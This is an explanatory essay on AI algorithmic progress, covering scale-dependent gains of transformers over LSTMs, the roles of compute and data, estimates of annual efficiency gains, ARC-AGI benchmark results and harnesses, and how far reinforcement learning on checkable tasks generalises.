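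Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* interprets the original version of the results as a gain of about 6 times at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 28 times at 10^17. Increasing compute by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the gain by about 4.7, so the gain grows roughly as compute to the power 0.33. If the pattern held for another factor of 100, the gain would be about 130 times at 10^19 operations.

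| Operations | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6× | Experiment |
| 10^17 | 28× | Edge of the experiments |
| 10^19 | about 130× | Extrapolation |
| 10^23 | about 2,800× | Extrapolation |

The last step is much riskier than the one before it because it goes a million times beyond the largest LSTM experiments, and small errors in the exponent compound over that range. The fitted values of α imply that the gain grows with the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. Starting from the same 28-fold gain, that exponent would give a gain of about 170 times at 10^19 operations and 6,000 times at 10^23.

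The November 2026 revision of the paper estimates a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023, including innovations other than the transformer. It gives a range of 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger and the researchers hold the LSTM's or transformer's loss at 10^16 operations to its measured value. Without that constraint, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. Nobody has spent years learning how to train very large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and larger experiments would be well worth paying for.

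The Chinchilla rule was the other important innovation whose value grew with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Forethought notes that the two rules perform about equally well at 10^20 operations, but that the Chinchilla rule is worth a tenfold gain or more at the scale of the largest models. The Chinchilla rule and the transformer together account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. The 3,360-fold total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and better data or many small innovations might make up the difference.

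### Why "ideas or compute" is partly a false choice

This table uses the extrapolated figures to compare a world that had only the new architecture with one that had only bigger computers. A value of 1 is the performance of an LSTM trained with 10^17 operations, and the other values are how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match each combination of architecture and compute.

| | 10^17 operations | 10^23 operations |
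|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 1 million |
| Transformer | 28 | 2.8 billion |

The idea alone gives a 28-fold gain, and the compute alone gives a million-fold gain. If the two effects were independent, together they would give a 28-million-fold gain, but in this example the combined gain is 100 times larger. That extra factor of 100 exists only because developers had both, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

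Growth in computing power can therefore be mistaken for a stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that get bigger every year but don't otherwise change. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Forethought points out that mixture of experts may help more at larger scales, since one study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

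Forecasts that treat the inputs as independent can therefore go wrong. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies compute growth of about fourfold a year by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get about tenfold annual growth in effective compute. If compute stopped growing, some of the growth in algorithmic efficiency would probably stop too. Using the original version of the LSTM study, Forethought calculates that the gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations.

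*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. Capability rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, A, but only until A reaches the amount of training compute, T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Increasing T to 100 then raises capability to 10,000 with no further improvement in the algorithms.

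This gives some support to the view that compute is the bottleneck, because more compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. At 10^15 operations, a carelessly built transformer might lose to a well-tuned LSTM. At today's scale, Forethought argues, even a very badly built one would win easily. But the same evidence also supports the view that progress depends on new ideas. If the extrapolation is roughly right, without the transformer the field would have needed thousands of times more compute to get where it was by 2023. A few large advances seem to have mattered more than the many small ones, as someone who expects AGI to need another large advance would predict. However, the transformer was a new architecture trained by gradient descent, so it is weak evidence on whether the next advance has to be a new learning rule.

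### Compute at the frontier

More recent models provide stronger evidence for the importance of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, developer and release date. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

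In their equation, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score, which is the natural logarithm of the share of answers that are right divided by the share that are wrong. Compute for the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. For a model that starts at 20%, the shared improvements alone would raise the score to about 33%, and the growth in compute alone would raise it to about 82%.

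Methods mattered much more for smaller models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of their compute than those at the 10th, even within one company and after adjusting for release date. Some of that spread presumably reflects choices about data and specialisation.

The split at the frontier may credit compute with some gains that came from better methods, because the equation gives each improvement the same value at every scale, even if it helps mainly large models. Whitfill's objection also applies here, because companies don't choose their compute at random. All 809 models appeared long after the transformer, so the study can't measure how far compute would have taken the field without that architecture.

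The data also end before most of the progress from reasoning models. Ho observes in his essay that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which neither bigger computers nor algorithms that improve with scale can easily explain. He thinks better data is a more likely reason.

### Better data that looks like better algorithms

Ho was suspicious of his own field's estimates of efficiency gains. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

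Developers used to train on web pages with little cleaning. They now filter heavily, generate synthetic text and pay specialists for examples of the tasks they want models to do. One supplier of such data, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can also reduce the compute that the small model needs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of a larger model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

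*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's website in September 2026, measured the gains from better data and better training recipes separately. The researchers took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data had the same effect as 12.0 times more compute, and six years of better recipes the same effect as 3.7 times more. Together they gave a 1.57-fold improvement a year, or about 15-fold over the period, well short of the 44-fold improvement (12.0 × 3.7) expected if the gains simply multiplied.

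The results come from ten fairly easy tests, and the best training data would differ for other tests. The researchers also caution against dismissing the work on models, because much of it made training stable on huge numbers of chips, a benefit that can't be seen in a small experiment. They compare the models of 2019 to sailboats, whose cargo had to be chosen carefully, and today's models to container ships.

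Large models may be less sensitive to the quality of their training data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of web text containing 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it beat all five filtered versions after enough training. Some models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

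Mohri and colleagues predict that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, not filtering the data could become the best choice once training uses around 10^30 operations. That is about 10,000 times 10^26, the likely minimum for the largest training runs by 2025 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Filtering therefore probably still helps, but its benefit shrinks with scale, whereas the transformer's grows. Filtering also cannot add to the stock of text, so improvements from it must eventually run out.

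If data explains much of past progress, a data shortage would be more serious than the usual division of progress into compute and algorithms suggests. For work that leaves no written record, developers might need millions of examples of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it. Better data also sometimes depends on better ideas. For example, someone had to think of training a classifier to pick out useful web pages, and whether that counts as an algorithm or as data is largely a matter of definition.

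### How fast efficiency improves each year

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match a level another model has already reached falls over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a general capability index, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies a 16-fold improvement a year, while an average weighted towards the lines the author trusted most implies about 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale of capability.

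| Source | What it covers | Improvement per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over the LSTM, 2012–2023 | about 2.1× | Very sensitive to the exponents |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64×, after an update |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
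| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× for the following year |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. Catch-up estimates include gains from distilling larger models and from training after the base model, and they are higher when developers prepare models for particular tests. They also rest on very few models. For example, Ho's essay mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

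The choice of score can matter just as much. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed to recognise images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months. The first rate is about threefold a year and the second about 250,000-fold. Projecting the second rate for even one full year would be unwise.

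Insiders' estimates of algorithmic progress may also be inflated by double counting. In 2025, Amodei guessed that better algorithms and more efficient ways of running them were worth about a fourfold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that seven years at that rate would be a 16,000-fold gain, and suggests that some gains are being counted twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the difficulty of connecting them might lower the share of capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If engineers get it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although they have only recovered capacity that was already counted when the chips were bought. The essay estimates that, apart from the transformer and better data, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have probably been worth less than tenfold in total.

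Ho's best guess is that progress is about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Progress of several-fold a year seems likely, but the evidence is too weak to show how much comes from new algorithms.

### What efficiency cannot measure

All these estimates concern tasks that both the old and new methods can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes efficiency, how much work a system does with a given amount of compute, from capability, the range of tasks it can do at all. Models that treat research as a single quantity imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to running many copies of a weak AI system.

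Suppose an old method levels off at 60% on some test however much compute it gets, while a new method can reach 90%. The new method might need half as much compute to reach 50%, which is a twofold gain in compute efficiency. The old method can't reach 70% with any amount of compute, so the gain at that score has no finite value. A study that compares the methods only at scores both have reached will report a twofold improvement and miss the most important difference, which is that only the new method can score above 60%.

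People who want a new kind of learning usually have this second sort of difference in mind. An algorithm that let a model learn an office's procedures from 20 examples and remember them a year later might not improve its ability to predict Wikipedia. It could even make pretraining less efficient, in which case it would count as a step backwards by the measures in this section. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that RL on checkable tasks and the ability to handle images changed what models could do in ways that a compute multiplier doesn't capture well.

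The record of past efficiency gains is therefore good evidence that major algorithmic ideas need a lot of compute to be useful, but it does little to show whether general AI needs another such idea. That depends on whether present methods stop improving on some tasks that people can learn, which researchers can investigate by giving models problems unlike those they trained on.

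## Whether AI can learn unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure the ability to learn a new task with little practice, which critics say current AI methods lack. In March 2026 the leading AI models all scored below 1% on the newest version, although people with no training had solved every game in it. Six months later a model scored 99.9%. How much we can conclude about learning algorithms from this improvement depends on what changed in those six months.

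### Why Chollet separates skill from learning

In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unknown tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with Mike Knoop, describes it more simply as how quickly a system can learn new skills.

A high score on a familiar task doesn't measure how well a system learns unfamiliar ones. With enough data and compute, even a slow learner can become very skilled at a fixed task. If a Go program has played millions of games against itself, its results don't show whether it learns quickly or has just had a lot of practice. A test of learning therefore has to use tasks the system has not practised, give it little information about each one, and depend as little as possible on what it already knows. Chollet's puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as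 basic geometry and the idea that objects persist and can collide.

ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives two examples of possible rules, that objects fall as if pulled by gravity and that everything disappears except the largest shape. Under the gravity rule, a blue cell at the top left of a 3-by-3 grid and a red cell in the centre would both drop straight down to the bottom row. Because every puzzle has its own rule, remembering old puzzles should be of little use.

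People need about 30 seconds to solve a typical puzzle, but AI systems struggled with the puzzles for years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force program search. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts the best scores before the 2024 contest at around 34%, even though language models had grown enormously since 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that models with pretraining alone still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Two newer methods raised scores in 2024: test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights to each puzzle, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and o3.

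ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder, for example by requiring solvers to apply several in sequence. People take about five minutes per puzzle. That December, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, the highest score of any commercial model that ARC Prize had verified. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90% on both versions by July 2026.

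By then, however, high scores on the grid puzzles had become hard to interpret. A program can check the answers, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When its testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching the colours that ARC puzzles use. A model this familiar with the format may score well through the practised skill that Chollet wanted to exclude.

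### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what the keys do, realise that a picture in the top left corner is the target, and turn the container the right way before dipping it. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

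To make practice less useful, ARC Prize published only 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and share few of their mechanics with the public ones. The designers also tested the games for novelty. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too alike.

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took with a human baseline:

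level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. To limit costs, the official runs also stop an AI at five times the human number of actions. The last row is therefore only theoretical, because an official run would have ended after 50 actions with a score of zero. Only moves in the game count, so an AI can think for any length of time before each one.

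An AI that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a weaker level elsewhere in the game. (The paper's formula would allow 1.15², or 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's announcement both give 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which total 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that completes only the first four of five levels can earn at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%.

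### Which humans the score refers to

Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At the launch in March, it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a switch to the median player on each level, counting only people who completed it. With an even number of finishers, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two. It made the switch mainly because luck could affect the results. In at least one level, a harmless-looking early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to reach. The same revision raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, so they explain almost none of the rise later in the year.

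The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games show a total of 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42%, succeeded. Two of the games had only two successful players each. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Results on the grid puzzles were similar. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* reports that crowd-workers in an independent study averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one worker.

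The forum commenter momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to produce an impressive result. That is too harsh, because the March models were also far below 48%. But momom2 is right that 100% was not a typical person's score, and a model that reaches it has done much better than most of the people ARC Prize tested.

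### Six months of scores

A harness, the software around a model, can keep or discard the model's reasoning from earlier moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the visible notes the model writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations when they no longer fit in the model's context window. The scores in the table are for hidden games unless marked otherwise.

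| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

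The December figures come from the results that ARC Prize released on the 4th, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported them.

With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. It found instead that a leading model either fails to understand a game or plays it in about as many actions as a person.

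Astra was much more expensive than the human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Action counts measure how much experience of a game a player needs, but not how much computation goes into using that experience.

### What went wrong in the spring

Earlier failures help explain what changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs and the reasoning behind them, and found three common problems. AI tools did a first pass, and people checked the findings.

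The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. Claude Opus 4.7 saw within its first six moves of the game cd82 that one key rotated the container and another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should aim the container and then dip it to copy the target, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout because of a superficial resemblance, and wasted its moves testing that theory. Critics of narrow learning would predict something close to this, because the model's prior knowledge interfered with its use of new evidence.

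The third problem was winning a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required pushing objects into matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Three months later, OpenAI published an explanation that faulted the test more than its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind the moves. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

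OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, replaced the conversation with a summary when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

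Lost reasoning could explain some of the failures in the spring, especially where a model found the right idea and then dropped it. But it doesn't explain Opus 4.7's teleporting theory, which was wrong from the start and which a better memory would have preserved.

### The model, its training or the harness

Both the model and the harness made a large difference. With the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised the score on hidden games from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Changing the harness while keeping Astra at its highest reasoning setting raised the score to 98.6%, a further gain of 36 points. A similar harness change raised Sol's score by only 25 points, even on easier games, and left it far below 100%.

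The two effects are also hard to separate, because the standard harness discards a model's reasoning, and a model loses less if it can write everything important into its notes. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained in its plan.

ARC Prize's results at different reasoning settings don't fully fit OpenAI's explanation. With Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the provider adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the long record of moves may therefore matter as much as preserving the model's private reasoning.

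Critics could object that a model's score with a harness partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built the harness, and for some harnesses this is true. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses while looking at only three public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but on the game bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, so a perfect score is informative only if the games were hidden. The same caveat applies to NVIDIA's announcement in August that its AVO agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% (NVIDIA, 2026).

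OpenAI's settings are different because nobody developed them for these games. Chollet accepted this distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allowed general settings available to every customer, provided the settings and the cost are reported clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Some would still prefer the standard score because they think, as ARC Prize does, that an AGI should manage with only its own notes. But people keep their train of thought between moves, so the score with the adapter is arguably a fairer comparison with them.

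Training is the hardest factor to assess. ARC Prize had warned that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation games, and its account of Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI did. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still use similar games to train it to explore a strange grid world without instructions. If Astra had such practice, it still had to learn each hidden game for itself, but the result would be weaker evidence of how well it learns other kinds of tasks.

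### Small systems that train during the test

ARC Prize also runs contests for open-source systems, which must work offline and so cannot use the leading commercial models. The winner in 2025 scored 24.03% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In 2026 four teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. Yi-Chia Chen, who worked with the Vienna nonprofit research initiative Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, according to the German-language press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

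Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, a broad term for methods that adjust a system to the problem in front of it. Test-time training is the version that changes the weights. It won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the 2025 winners used it too. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that works roughly like this:

1. It turns the few demonstrations into many by altering all the grids in the same way. Three demonstrations in eight rotations and reflections make 24.
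2. It trains on these examples by gradient descent. To keep this quick, it leaves the main weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the addition might consist of 16,000 numbers instead of a million.
3. It produces possible answers for the test grid.
4. It checks how probable each answer looks from several of the altered views and picks the best overall. An answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in two views has a combined score of 0.09, so it loses to one with 0.5 in both, which scores 0.25.

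This counters the claim that gradient descent can't learn from a handful of examples. It can, if the network starts with suitable knowledge and the system creates useful variations of the examples. But the designers have to supply some of the knowledge needed to create those variations. For example, someone had to know that a rule about coloured grids normally still holds when the grids are rotated, which wouldn't be true of a page of text.

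The contest systems are also specialists. Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data. Training and testing together took about four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. It is impressively efficient, but it is also a fair example of narrow task learning.

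Progress on the games was nearly as fast. Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview contest with 12.58%, using a small network that used RL to learn which actions would change the screen. By mid-2026 the same team was leading with an open language model that, according to ARC Prize, plays by writing and running Python code. The team won the final contest with 72.56%, 1.4 points ahead of Chen in second place. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

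### Whether it was an algorithmic advance

Much from 2026 supports the view that present methods suffice. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra identifies no new learning rule. Within a game, the model learned in context, through the reasoning and notes it built up as it played. Two settings already available to customers nearly tripled an existing model's score, so that model had some of the ability before anyone measured it properly.

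The result is also relevant to the dispute about sample efficiency, where the fair comparison is how much more experience a trained model needs to learn something new. ARC-AGI-3 measures almost exactly that, and Astra needed about half as much experience as the median person who finished a level.

Chollet's side can read the same history as evidence that the field needed a new idea and found one in 2024. Larger pretrained models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 over five years, and scores rose sharply only when systems began to adapt during the test, by reasoning or by training. The harness may be another new idea of this kind. ARC Prize points out that chain-of-thought reasoning began as an outside harness around GPT-3 before OpenAI developed it into o1, and expects the best harness ideas of 2026 to end up inside models as well. A procedure for selecting what to keep from each move is arguably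 a learning algorithm, even though it changes the system's notes rather than its weights.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to call these methods. Reasoning, test-time training and compaction are algorithmic advances in the ordinary sense, but none replaces gradient descent. The evidence counts heavily against the stronger claim that networks trained with current methods cannot learn unfamiliar rules efficiently. A defender of that claim would now have to argue that small games don't test the relevant kind of unfamiliarity.

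### What ARC Prize thinks is still missing

That argument has some merit. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, and it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most of the real world, the games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a definite goal. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes, so the games can't test whether a model could learn something that takes a person months. Players also don't have to remember anything from one game to the next.

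ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. In September the foundation was also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself.

A sceptic might see each new version of the test as moving the goalposts, and ARC Prize more or less agrees, since it describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target by definition. Each version has remained difficult for AI for less time than the one before: about five years for ARC-AGI-1, 16 months for ARC-AGI-2 and six months for ARC-AGI-3.

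Invention will be harder to test than learning a game, because the designers have to decide in advance what counts as a new idea. ARC Prize describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as AI working exhaustively through a problem that people had already formalised. Many mathematicians would say that a proof that had eluded everyone for so long must contain some invention. To settle whether AI can invent, ARC-AGI-4 will need tasks that separate finding the right question from answering it and that can still be scored.

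## How far reinforcement learning on checkable tasks carries over

Developers can use any task that a program can score to train models as well as test them. If models learn only the tasks they are trained on, general AI would need either training tasks for every kind of work or a better way of learning. If they also learn general problem-solving habits, as Amodei expects, a large and varied set of tasks might be enough.

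### What game-playing agents learned

By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 could beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a popular Atari collection. But DeepMind trained it separately on each game, and each trained version could play only that game.

Researchers at OpenAI trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. The pattern was similar across the 16 games in a follow-up called Procgen. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in thousands of generated worlds. These agents could make a fair attempt at games they had never practised, such as hide and seek, but only inside the same simulator.

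Both sides can cite these results. Researchers got the agents to generalise better by giving them more varied practice, without changing the learning rule. But the agents needed to practise on thousands of levels, whereas a child who has played ten levels of a platform game can usually make progress on the eleventh.

### One update, step by step

RL with verifiable rewards samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, describe a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also divides by the spread of the rewards:

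advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that answer.

Suppose a model has to multiply two large numbers. It works out the answer in steps 25% of the time and guesses otherwise. In a group of four answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Method | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
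|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works it out | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Guesses | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Guesses | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Guesses | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Suppose the model has one adjustable number for each method, and the difference between the two numbers sets the odds. Averaged over the four answers, the update is +0.43 to the number for working it out and −0.43 to the number for guessing. A learning rate of 0.5 halves both changes, so the difference grows by 0.43, which multiplies the odds by e^0.43, or 1.54. The probability of working it out therefore rises from 25% to 34%.

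A real model has no separate number for each method, so training makes a method more common only by making its tokens more probable. In this example, the model could already multiply, and training only made it do so more often. Researchers disagree about whether RL ever does more than that.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.99^256). Many tries can therefore reveal abilities that a single try would usually miss. The following invented example uses two test problems.

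| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning can make a model far better on a single try but leave it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models on mathematics, code and visual problems. In one training run, the share of problems solved on a single try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. When the researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, they found valid reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. By contrast, training on a stronger model's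 solutions let a model solve problems that its base model could not.

A more recent paper, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. The base model solved all of them when given up to 64 tries. But the training was short, and the paper also found that longer RL could modestly improve reasoning.

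Other researchers have since found cases where RL taught something new. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles about building robot-sorting factories, written in a programming language they had invented. On one family of puzzles, the base model failed in all 128 tries. Ordinary RL failed too, because when every answer in a group is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards after about 100 training steps. For roughly 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles.

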